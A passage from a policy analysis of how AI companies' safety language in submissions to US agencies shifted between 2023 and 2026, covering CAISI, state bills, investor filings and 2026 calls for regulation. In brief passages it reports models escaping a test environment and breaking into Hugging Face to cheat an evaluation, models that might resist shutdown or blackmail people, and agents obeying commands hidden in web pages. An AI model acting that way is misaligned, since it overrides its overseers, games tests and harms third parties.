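However, the Forum already existed under Biden, when its members wrote about severe dangers themselves. OpenAI cited the Forum's definition of red-teaming in the same 2024 submission that described its biological experiment. Anthropic and Google continued to write about weapons testing in 2025.

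The Forum also did not take up what its members had dropped. It did not discuss loss of control or ask for any legal duty on developers. A joint statement tends to contain only what every member can accept, so the Forum was unlikely to propose anything as contentious as licences. At most, companies relied on the Forum to discuss threats from weapons and cyberattacks.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

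The government changed its own vocabulary within three months of the consultation's deadline. Before the change, the Commerce Department's May 2024 strategy for the AI Safety Institute was based on the principle that "beneficial AI depends on AI safety". The institute was meant to advance the science of AI safety and make responsible innovation easier. The department wanted to work with other countries so that societies that uphold "human rights, safety, and trust" would write the rules for AI. The institute also tested models from companies that volunteered, sometimes jointly with its British counterpart.

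On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), its tasks would include:

- making voluntary agreements with developers and testing models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons"
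- assessing American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition
- looking for back doors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems
- writing guidelines on AI security and helping industry develop voluntary standards
- guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments

The answers to the four questions are mixed here too. The harm and the remedy in weapons testing stayed much the same, and so did the obligation, because companies had always taken part voluntarily. The government therefore recast weapons testing more completely than either OpenAI or Anthropic did.

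Other tasks changed in substance. CAISI would look for covert behaviour in adversaries' models but had no matching task for American ones. The emphasis on "demonstrable" risks also gives less weight to dangers that nobody has yet demonstrated, which in 2025 included most forms of losing control of AI. The department had once wanted to write rules with other countries, but now it wanted protection from their rules.

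Much of the list resembles what OpenAI had requested in March, when it suggested "reimagining" the institute. OpenAI wanted a single "front door" to the government, and CAISI became industry's "primary point of contact". OpenAI had also asked for checks on foreign models and pressure on foreign regulators. The resemblance doesn't prove influence, because the White House had its own reasons to want these things.

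Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, called the change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvão (2025), who led the Harvard study, saw a shift from managing long-term risk to pursuing speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie's description fits the weapons tests, and Carvão's fits the tasks on competition and foreign regulation.

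### What the new language gained and lost

The best argument that safety was recast as national security is that government testing continued under an administration that disliked talk of safety. Platformer reported in March 2025 that the institute was "being gutted", but in May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none, which let testers see what a model could really do. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings. Anthropic had asked the government to provide computing facilities for such testing.

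National security was also a genuine reason for such tests because, as the Frontier Model Forum pointed out, the government knows things about CBRN threats that no one else does.

It is harder to show that the language saved the institute. Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a "guise" for censorship and regulation, so he distrusted at least some appeals to it. Some supporters of the institute made other arguments. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, told OSTP that without the institute's standards, states would write conflicting rules. MacKenzie credited support from lawmakers in both parties, industry groups and the public.

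The main drawback of framing safety as national security is that it leaves out accidents. An argument about foreign enemies covers spies and terrorists, but not a model that causes harm nobody intended. In November 2026, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) described growing public anxiety about "out-of-control artificial intelligence agents". OpenAI and Anthropic had left this danger almost entirely out of their March 2025 submissions.

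The language of national security also strengthens the case for racing China. Suppose a government test finds that an unreleased American model can help someone make a pathogen. Public safety is a good reason to delay the model's release, but if testing is also meant to help the US stay ahead of China, officials must weigh that danger against the harm the delay would do to national security.

In its 2025 submission, Anthropic warned about Claude and biological weapons and also said it wanted American "dominance" in AI. One could defend this position by arguing that a longer lead over China would give American developers more time to be careful, but Anthropic did not make that argument in the submission.

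Testing for national security may also be easier to keep secret. In 2023 Anthropic wanted developers to disclose their evaluations, partly so researchers could see where the tests fell short. In June 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. The reason is unclear and may not be the national security label. Transformer also reported that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies had a legal duty to act on CAISI's findings.

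By November 2026 the organisation had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Some critics feared that the White House would alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more money.

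## How far the government's questions shaped the answers

The companies' language changed between 2023 and 2025, but so did the questions they were answering. NTIA asked how outsiders could check AI systems, and less than two years later OSTP asked how the United States could dominate the field. A company that only answered the questions would have written less about safety in 2025 even if its views had not changed.

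### The questions side by side

The table compares five of the official notices. It omits NTIA's 2024 notice on open model weights, which dealt with one way of releasing models.

| Notice | Main request | Where safety came in | Page limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA, April 2023 | Policies on audits, assessments and certification | One of several qualities that audits could check | None stated |
| OSTP, May 2023 | Priorities for a national AI strategy | Questions on oversight, licensing and national security risks | 10 |
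| NIST, December 2023 | Advice on evaluations, red-teaming, synthetic content and standards | Questions on testing for weapons and cyber risks | 25 |
| OSTP, February 2025 | Priority actions to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" | "Technical and safety standards" and "risks, regulation and governance", among about 20 topics | 15 |
| OSTP, September 2025 | Federal rules that hinder AI | A question on how to change rules while keeping their purpose | None stated |

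Most of NTIA's 34 questions were practical. It asked when in a system's life an audit should take place, who should pay for it, what records developers should keep, and whether trade secrets were an obstacle. It did not mention weapons, loss of human control or licences. The closest it came was asking whether accountability measures could deal with "emergent risks", and what a federal AI law should include. This partly explains why so little of the text in the 2023 letters, 2 per cent or less, was about catastrophic risk. OpenAI went beyond the questions by supporting licensing.

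NTIA also gave companies a chance to raise the subjects that filled the 2025 submissions. It asked whether accountability measures would unduly affect "the competitiveness of U.S. developers", whether requirements should be uniform across the country, and how intellectual property rights affected audits. OpenAI did not use these questions to write about China, state laws or copyright. But the questions were narrow. The one on intellectual property, for example, concerned obstacles to audits, such as trade secrets, rather than whether developers may train on copyrighted novels.

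Six weeks later, OSTP asked more directly whether "voluntary or mandatory oversight" would reduce the risks of AI, and whether the government could learn from registration and licensing in other industries. It asked separately about AI's benefits and risks for national security, and cited the ban on exporting advanced chips to China as a step the Biden administration had already taken. National security was therefore a normal subject to raise with the White House in 2023.

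NIST (2023) asked the most specific questions about danger. It asked for ways to measure whether AI increased CBRN risks or helped attackers find and exploit weaknesses in software. It also asked about randomised trials with human subjects, the limits of red-teaming, and the skills a red team needs.

The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, published on OSTP's behalf in February 2025, invited comments on any relevant AI policy topic. It still listed safety standards and risks, along with "explainability and assurance of AI model outputs", which is close to what NTIA had asked about. It also listed energy, data centres, intellectual property, procurement and export controls. The notice does not mention China or state laws by name.

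Each of OpenAI's five strategies fits at least one topic on this list, so the list helps explain what OpenAI wrote about, but not why it said so little about safety. The page limit is a better excuse, because OpenAI used all 15 pages and would have had to cut something to add a section on safety. Google used only 12 pages, so it had room to say more.

The autumn notice, OSTP's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), had the narrowest subject. Its six questions were about federal laws, rules and policies that obstruct AI. Even so, OSTP wrote that the country could not realise AI's benefits "through complete de-regulation" and needed policies that protected the public interest. It also wrote that existing methods of testing and certification assume a static product, while an AI system may keep learning, a problem a company could have addressed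 by proposing a better test.

### Three causes that are hard to separate

If a company supported licences in 2023 and did not mention them in 2025, its 2025 submission alone would not show why. The agency may not have asked about them. The company may still have wanted licences but expected Trump's officials to reject the idea and think less of its other requests. Or it may no longer have wanted them.

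The effect of the question is especially hard to separate from the effect of the reader because the government both writes the question and reads the answers. NTIA's announcement of its 2023 consultation, which CAIDP reprinted, said that companies "have a responsibility to make sure their AI products are safe" before release, and it compared AI with food and cars. By contrast, the 2025 notice said that Biden's executive order had "hampered the private sector's ability to innovate". The White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) described the plan as "the first step in securing and advancing American AI dominance".

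OpenAI stopped asking for licences before the change of president, so that change can't be why it stopped. It could still explain why OpenAI did not return to the subject in 2025.

A clean test would compare a company's answers to the same question from two different governments, or to two different questions from the same government at about the same time. No pair of submissions allows exactly this comparison, but some come close enough to be useful.

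### Companies that answered the same notice

Every company that answered the Action Plan notice saw the same list of topics and wrote for the same officials. Yet Anthropic devoted about five times as large a share of its submission to safety as OpenAI did, counting national security testing as safety content. The notice alone therefore did not determine how much companies wrote about safety.

That gap comes from the companies' own choices, not from the wording of the notice or the change of president. But they may have chosen differently for reasons other than their views about safety. In January 2025 OpenAI had announced a $500 billion commitment to data centres, according to Lehane. It therefore had a strong reason to devote its 15 pages to power lines and permits, and perhaps to avoid annoying the officials who could speed them up.

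The Institute for Progress data suggest the same conclusion, since the leading developers recommended gathering evidence of AI's risks less often than other respondents to the notice did.

However, comparing companies within one year cannot explain why Anthropic and OpenAI both devoted far less of their text to safety in 2025 than in 2023. The government's new question may have been a large part of the reason.

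### OpenAI's answers to different questions

OpenAI's February 2024 submission followed NIST's questions closely. OpenAI said it would focus on three topics from NIST's notice: evaluating capabilities, red-teaming, and synthetic media. NIST had asked about randomised trials, and OpenAI described its own. The submission also had separate headings for the limits of red-teaming and the composition of red teams, both of which NIST had asked about.

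By a rough count, about two-thirds of OpenAI's text was about evaluations and red-teaming. The rest was mostly about watermarks, metadata and other ways to identify AI-generated images. Two-thirds is slightly more than the safety share of OpenAI's 2023 letter to NTIA, and nearly 20 times the share in its March 2025 submission.

OpenAI was willing to write at length about safety when an agency asked about it. But by March 2025 the country had a new president and OpenAI had a new head of policy, so comparing the two submissions cannot show how much of the fall in safety content came from the change in questions. Even NIST's detailed notice left OpenAI some choice about what to address. For example, it did not take up the questions on global technical standards or on assessing AI's effects on human rights.

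OpenAI's two 2025 submissions allow a better comparison, because they went to the same office under the same president and both came from Lehane. The autumn notice encouraged comments on safety less than the February one did, yet OpenAI wrote more about it. Roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the October letter concerned safety testing, CAISI and the design of possible new AI rules, compared with 3 to 4 per cent in March. This estimate is less precise than the earlier paragraph count, but the increase is too large to be due to rounding.

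Some of the new text answered OSTP's question directly. OpenAI complained that export rules, a federal obstacle of the kind OSTP had asked about, could delay tests for CBRN risks. So a question about deregulation can produce safety content, although it will tend to be about removing obstacles to tests rather than requiring them.

OSTP had asked about federal rules, but much of OpenAI's October letter was about other subjects, including its requests for public money and protection from state laws. OpenAI evidently raised subjects that mattered to it whether or not the agency had asked about them, as it had in 2023 when it told NTIA about licences. It is therefore hard to blame OpenAI's near silence on safety standards in March on the wording of the February notice, which did mention them.

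The administration's preferences more plausibly explain the change between March and October. By October the administration had backed CAISI, so OpenAI knew that the White House accepted some kinds of testing. OpenAI may also have developed its own proposals in those seven months. The two submissions fit either explanation.

### Subtracting Anthropic's change from OpenAI's

Economists often use difference-in-differences when something changes for everyone at once. They measure the change in each of two groups and subtract one change from the other. If the common event affected both groups equally, the subtraction removes its effect and leaves only what was particular to one group. Here, the groups are OpenAI and Anthropic, and the common event is the change in both the question and the government.

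The table uses the middle of each range from the earlier paragraph count.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI's fall minus Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety share, 2023 | 59.5% | 74% | |
| Safety share, 2025, with national security testing | 3.5% | 19.5% | |
| Fall, with national security testing | 56 points | 54.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Safety share, 2025, without it | 0% | 7% | |
| Fall, without it | 59.5 points | 67 points | −7.5 points |

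If national security testing counts as safety content, OpenAI's share fell 56 percentage points, from 59.5% to 3.5%, and Anthropic's fell 54.5 points, from 74% to 19.5%. By this estimate OpenAI's fall was 1.5 points larger, but given the ranges in the original count, it could be anywhere from 5 points smaller to 8 points larger, so there may well be no difference. Without national security testing, Anthropic's share fell 7.5 points more than OpenAI's, with a range from no difference to 15 points.

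In these results, OpenAI's share of safety content fell no further in percentage points than Anthropic's. That comparison is misleading because OpenAI started with a lower share, and so had fewer points to lose, and it lost almost all of them. Under the stricter definition, it could not have lost as many points as Anthropic even by deleting every sentence about safety.

Comparing proportions gives a different result. With national security testing included, OpenAI's share fell from 59.5 to 3.5 per cent, so it kept about 6 per cent of its original share. Anthropic's fell from 74 to 19.5 per cent, so it kept about 26 per cent. If OpenAI had kept the same proportion as Anthropic, its 2025 share would have been between 15 and 16 per cent, about 12 points higher than it was. On this calculation, something particular to OpenAI accounts for those 12 points.

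Both versions assume that the new question would have reduced the two companies' safety shares equally, either by the same number of points or by the same proportion. But Anthropic copied NTIA's questions into its 2023 letter, so its text may have depended more on what NTIA asked, and the new question may have reduced its safety share more than OpenAI's. In that case, Anthropic's fall overstates the question's effect on OpenAI's share, and more than 12 points of OpenAI's fall are due to OpenAI itself.

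The calculation also cannot detect any retreat that both companies made. If each had decided for its own reasons to cut safety content by 20 points, the two cuts would cancel out. The result measures only the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic, using one submission from each company in each year. Their shared fall of more than 50 points could have come from the question, the government, or similar decisions at both companies.

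### The 2026 consultation on AI agents

The Trump administration asked directly about risk in January 2026. In NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), CAISI sought advice on securing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, for example by browsing the web or running other software. One topic was how to restrict and monitor what an agent can reach. NIST said the replies would inform voluntary guidelines and CAISI's own research and evaluations.

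Agents can mistake data for instructions, which is an unusual weakness. An attacker can hide a command in a web page, and an agent that reads the page while working for its user may obey it. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is adapted from the reply of Perplexity, an AI search company. It says that agents upset core assumptions about the separation of code from data, the limits of a program's authority, and how predictably a program runs.

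The consultation drew more than 80 substantive comments, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026). Anthropic replied on 9 March, the deadline, and called CAISI's questions "urgent". The Frontier Model Forum wrote in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) that agents have many of the risks of the models they run on, and that their additional abilities create new ones. It also cited security work by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

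AI companies and their industry body wrote about risk when this administration asked. This is weak evidence that safety content returned at the companies that had dropped it, because Anthropic and the Forum had both written about severe risks in March 2025, when the question was much less direct. Replies from OpenAI, Meta and Amazon would be better evidence, but it is unclear whether they, or Google, Microsoft and IBM, sent their own. Readers can check the public docket, NIST-2025-0035.

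Agent security is only a small part of safety. Some of its remedies help with other safety problems too, since restricting an agent's access to files and accounts limits the damage whether an attacker has hijacked it or the model itself is at fault. But a company could write a thorough reply about hidden commands, with a very high share of the text on security, and never mention catastrophic risks such as biological weapons or a model with harmful aims of its own.

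Commenters seem to have asked for few legal requirements. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), NIST's official summary, lists guidance, information-sharing and the promotion of standards among the roles they proposed for government. None of these would by itself oblige a developer to do anything. The lack of emphasis on legal requirements may again reflect the question, because CAISI had asked for help with voluntary guidelines.

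A better test would compare what a company told NIST in February 2024 with what it told CAISI, which is part of NIST, in March 2026. NIST and CAISI both asked for technical advice about risk, but under different presidents, and Anthropic responded to both. If it was as open about its models' dangers in 2026 as in 2024, the change of president is less likely to be the main reason it wrote so much less about safety in March 2025.

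## What counting words can show about a company's priorities

The fall in safety content shows that companies wrote less about safety to federal agencies. The count must be sound, and the submissions must match what the companies did elsewhere, before the fall can also show that they cared less. Their positions on state bills, their record on promises to the White House, their reports to investors and their conduct in 2026 all help to test this.

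### How a count misleads

The percentage of a company's submission that is about safety can fall even if the company writes just as much about safety as before. For example, 500 words about safety would make up 22 per cent of a 2,300-word letter, which is about the length of OpenAI's 2023 submission to NTIA, but only 8 per cent of a 6,000-word submission. Looking only at percentages could therefore mislead readers. Longer submissions don't explain OpenAI's fall, however, because the company wrote fewer words about safety.

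Searching for a word also produces false matches. OpenAI's 2023 letter uses "safety" nine times, but three of those uses do not describe a danger from AI models. Two are in the phrase "trust and safety", and the third is in "safety-critical", which describes industries such as air travel and drug manufacturing.

The same search misses the most alarming part of OpenAI's letter, the section on dangerous capabilities, which warns about malicious actors and misaligned models but never uses the word "safety". Anthropic's 2025 passage on DeepSeek and biological weapons, which Platformer quoted, doesn't use it either. Adding words such as "risk" and "security" to the search would catch these passages, but also text about financial risk and stolen trade secrets.

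A high count can show what a company chose to emphasise. Tech Brew (2025) found "freedom" 22 times in OpenAI's 15-page submission to OSTP. The repetition is good evidence that "freedom" was a slogan, but it doesn't show which of OpenAI's requests mattered most to it.

Word counts also don't measure how much a company is asking for. OpenAI's four paragraphs on registration and licensing in 2023 come to about 240 words, or a tenth of the letter. It gave about as much space to system cards, which it already published by choice, whereas a licensing agency could have stopped it from building a model. Meta wrote about nine pages on evaluations and safeguards in 2024 but opposed new binding rules, so it asked for less than OpenAI had in four paragraphs. Transformer criticised OpenAI's 2025 submission for this kind of weakness, noting that OpenAI had repeatedly stressed that its testing arrangement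 would be voluntary.

One remedy is to compare the strongest request in each document. OpenAI's went from a licence for developers in 2023 to voluntary testing in March 2025. Anthropic's strongest proposal for developers went from a halt on dangerous deployments to a testing requirement that would depend on further evidence. Both companies' requests became weaker by this measure too. The comparison requires judgement, because OpenAI said only that developers "could" need a licence.

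The last problem is the small number of documents. The main comparison uses one submission per company per year, so the results depend on which submission is chosen. If OpenAI's October 2025 letter were used instead of its March submission, the company's safety share for that year would be 10 to 15 per cent rather than 3 to 4. That is still far below the 2023 figure, so the fall is real in these documents, but its exact size is not reliable.

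### Positions on state bills

Even a perfect count would show only what a company told one audience. Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that wants stricter AI rules, thinks companies tell different audiences different things. In *The White House AI Action Plan*, a talk from mid-2025, he complained that companies discussed massive risks on podcasts but the training of ventilation engineers in Washington. He also said that when companies warned of "fragmented" regulation, they were trying to stop states from acting.

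The Future of Life Institute has compiled the companies' positions on state legislation, where they had to respond to specific duties. The table combines two versions of this list, one from summer 2025 and one from later that year.

| Company | SB 1047 (California, 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Federal preemption (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Raised concerns, then gave cautious support | Endorsed | None listed | Opposed |
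| OpenAI | Opposed | No public stance | None listed | Supported |
| Google | Opposed | Trade group opposed | Trade groups opposed | Supported |
| Meta | Opposed | No public stance | Affiliated groups opposed | Supported |

The list matches the submissions on the most important point, that Anthropic accepted legal duties more readily than the other three companies. It also adds to the evidence that OpenAI's retreat began under Biden. In 2024 OpenAI objected to SB 1047's requirements for outside evaluations and incident reports, a year after telling NTIA that licensed developers might have to assess risks before release.

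The list also helps clarify whether Meta asked for preemption in March 2025, which press accounts left unclear. The Future of Life Institute cites Meta's own filing as evidence that it did. Brakel's criticism is too broad to fit Anthropic, which lobbied against the proposed freeze on state laws. Anthropic was therefore willing to accept more regulation than its March submission indicated.

OpenAI's 2023 submission may have overstated the regulation it wanted. That year, according to FLI, OpenAI lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act and argued that models like GPT-4 should not face strict obligations unless someone adapted them for a specific use. This is consistent with OpenAI's letter to NTIA, in which it wanted licences only for future models. But it means OpenAI was resisting duties on its existing products while proposing them for products it had not yet built.

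FLI's entry for OpenAI on SB 53 is probably too generous. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company had lobbied against it. A few weeks before Governor Newsom signed the law, Lehane sent him a letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025), asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lehane pointed out that a state has no classified information to test with, which was a good reason to use federal tests. But a federal agreement might cover much less than the state law, and the company could choose whether to sign one.

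Lehane also told Newsom that state rules that burdened American companies would benefit their Chinese competitors, and he compared the situation to the Space Race. Newsom is a Democrat, which makes it less likely that OpenAI used its argument about China in March only to please Trump's White House.

### Promises to the White House

The voluntary commitments of 2023 can be used to test what companies do, rather than what policies they request. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators on subjects such as red-teaming, sharing information about dangers and protecting model weights. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. Two researchers scored each item separately, agreed about 76 per cent of the time, and settled their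 disagreements with their co-authors.

OpenAI scored highest of the 16 companies, with 83.3 per cent. Anthropic scored 80, Google 76.7, Microsoft 73.3, Amazon and Meta 66.7 each, and IBM 53.3. The average was 53 per cent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for red-teaming that covered every type of risk in the commitments, and for sharing information with the government. They shared it by giving the AI Safety Institute access to their models.

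This ranking doesn't match the submissions. OpenAI had stopped asking for licences by March 2024 and would almost drop safety from its submission a year later, yet it had documented more of its promised safety work than any other company. A company can stop asking for a law and still follow the practice it would require, and may even prefer this because it can change a voluntary practice without anyone's permission.

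The study can't show whether OpenAI's practice declined along with its safety text, because the researchers used evidence only up to 31 December 2024, about ten weeks before the Action Plan submissions. They also scored companies on what they disclosed rather than what they did, so a company would score zero if it protected its models well but said nothing about it, and could get full marks for publishing a good policy it ignored.

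Disclosure was especially poor on the security of model weights. Eleven companies, including Meta and IBM, scored zero, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored two-thirds. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 per cent in their abstract and 22.9 per cent in their results, but the company scores they describe fit the lower figure. Anthropic's score is consistent with its 2025 submission, which gave more than a tenth of its text to protecting AI laboratories from theft.

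### Reports to investors

Companies with publicly traded shares in the United States must list the main risks to their business in an annual report, the 10-K, filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Leaving out an important risk can lead to lawsuits or fines, so companies have a reason to include bad news that they might omit from a policy submission.

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 of these reports for terms such as "machine learning". They found that the share of companies mentioning AI as a risk rose from 4 per cent in reports for 2020 to over 43 per cent in reports for 2024, with most of the increase after 2022. At first sight, companies were telling investors more about AI risk over much the same period that OpenAI and Anthropic were telling the government less about safety.

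However, the two trends concern different risks. When the researchers closely read passages from 50 companies, they found that the most common risks were legal and competitive, such as the cost of new regulations or of falling behind in AI. They found nothing on dangerous capabilities. The 50 companies included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet.

Only two of the 385 matches that the researchers checked were not about AI. But a search can be this accurate at finding text about AI and still show nothing about catastrophic risk.

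These reports are consistent with what is known of the March 2025 submissions from Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which also seem to have said little about severe dangers. Google's statements varied more by audience. It asked OSTP for government tests for CBRN dangers, but the researchers found no mention of such dangers in Alphabet's report to investors. They point out that companies must disclose only risks to their own business, and may leave out wider harms for fear of lawsuits.

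OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies and filed no 10-Ks in those years. Anthropic first wrote at length for investors in October 2026, when it registered to sell shares to the public. According to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, 93 of the filing's 335 pages are about risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes warnings of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that might resist shutdown or blackmail people to stay in operation. In March 2025, Anthropic had told OSTP almost nothing about losing control of AI. The two documents had different readers, but the technology also changed in the 19 months between them, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference was due to the reader.

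The length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing is another misleading count. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts it at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public. But the next longest in her comparison, at 50,400 words, belongs to Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company that is not generally expected to endanger humanity. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read Anthropic's filing closely and found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, and played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, also objected that Anthropic said little about the risks to people other than investors.

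### The return of safety in 2026

OpenAI's public position changed sharply in 2026. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September, Lehane (2026) called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He used the word "safety" about 20 times and did not mention China. OpenAI's March 2025 submission, which he also sent, emphasized China more than safety.

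That weekend Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a slower pace of frontier development. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day, according to Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. The companies' priorities may never have changed, may have changed and then changed back, or may depend on events and audiences.

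It is plausible that Anthropic's priorities never changed. It proposed legal duties in 2023, gave cautious support to SB 1047 in 2024, and endorsed SB 53 in 2025. In 2026 it gave congressional offices a draft bill that would let the government block dangerous models. It had proposed a similar halt in 2023 but left it out in 2025.

In 2023 Anthropic left the threshold for researchers to work out, but the new version specifies one. According to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

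The draft could also override some state laws. In *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, Gold (2026) reported that the leak had put Anthropic on the defensive. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, replied that Anthropic had said since 2024 that only a very strong federal standard should override state safety laws. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes this reply and argues that the draft was not such a standard. Cimino accepted that parts of the draft needed improvement and promised to revise the section on preemption.

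OpenAI's priorities are harder to describe as constant. The company opposed one California safety bill and lobbied against another before calling for stricter rules, so at least its policy requests changed.

**OpenAI changed back.** Lehane gave some support to this explanation when he wrote that OpenAI was now backing some bills it had not endorsed before because of "the recent jump in capabilities". But he never mentioned licences, which were part of the 2023 proposals, and asked instead for mandatory testing, independent assessments and incident reports. He went further than OpenAI had in 2023 by accepting that development might have to stop. His support for four California bills was a smaller concession, because the legislature had already passed them and only the governor's decision remained.

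**Companies respond to incidents.** In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find information to help them cheat on an evaluation. In August, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor new models for such incidents during training and testing. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) also linked the September announcement to incidents of this kind.

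The July incident can't be the whole explanation for OpenAI's change in position, because OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) had already proposed a national framework on 3 June, based on state safety laws and a stronger CAISI, the federal testing centre. The incident more plausibly led OpenAI to make its request more urgent and add monitoring to it.

**Companies respond to their audience.** The timing fits this explanation well at first. In May, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that some officials were considering a formal review of new models before release. They were alarmed by Mythos, an Anthropic model that was very good at finding ways to exploit software flaws. OpenAI published its blueprint a month later, when asking for oversight no longer meant contradicting everyone in the administration.

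By September, however, Trump was calling talk of AI's risks to humanity a "hoax" meant to help China. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for regulation anyway, which they would not have done if they had written only what the president wanted to hear, as some readers suspected in March 2025. They may instead have been addressing Congress, the states, voters and future shareholders.

Anthropic's basic position seems to have been fairly steady, but the company said much more about it in some years than in others. OpenAI's requests, by contrast, changed in substance as models improved and the political risk of asking for regulation fell. Its own security failure then gave it another reason to ask.

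### The commercial motive

Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, gave a less flattering explanation for the September warnings, suggesting that the companies might want a slowdown because they were spending money so fast. This is a weak explanation for Anthropic, which had $131 billion on hand and positive cash flow in the first half of 2026, according to thezvi's reading of its filing. But Anthropic had also committed to about $800 billion of computing power, so a slower race could still save it money.

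Others thought the companies were trying to impress investors. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst quoted in the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, said they were using safety to build "a wall or a moat" against smaller competitors before selling shares. But Martin noted that AI stocks fell after the calls for restraint, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said safety concerns would delay his company's share sale. Investors evidently did not reward caution in the short term.

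The argument about competitors is stronger. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the monitoring OpenAI wanted in California could be too expensive for new companies. OpenAI made the same point in 2025, when it argued for fewer state rules. In September 2026 Lehane proposed limiting federal requirements to the few well-resourced laboratories building the most capable models. This would spare small companies but could still burden a new one that was catching up. Kimura accepted that a rule could both protect OpenAI's position and be necessary for safety.

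Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* quotes Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, who holds a similar view. He thinks many of the companies' safety views are "very genuinely held" but also sees large commercial interests. Cheaper Chinese models that anyone can download threaten the American companies that are warning about AI's dangers.

In brief replies to the Associated Press, Anthropic said it had called for regulation for several years, which its 2023 letter confirms, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A pause is better evidence of concern than an essay because it costs money and delays products, although OpenAI could end it at any time.

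Conrad Stosz, a former head of CAISI, said the companies were choosing their own evaluators instead of asking for more oversight from that agency. He was right that a company has more control over an evaluator it picks, but in June OpenAI had asked for CAISI to become the main federal institution for frontier safety.

Political donations complicate OpenAI's case further. Its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a group that opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) found that the group was spending millions on at least 48 congressional races. OpenAI said the donation was personal, and the group said it wanted a strong national framework. The couple reportedly withdrew a pledge of another $25 million, but the group was still campaigning with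 their first donation while OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules.
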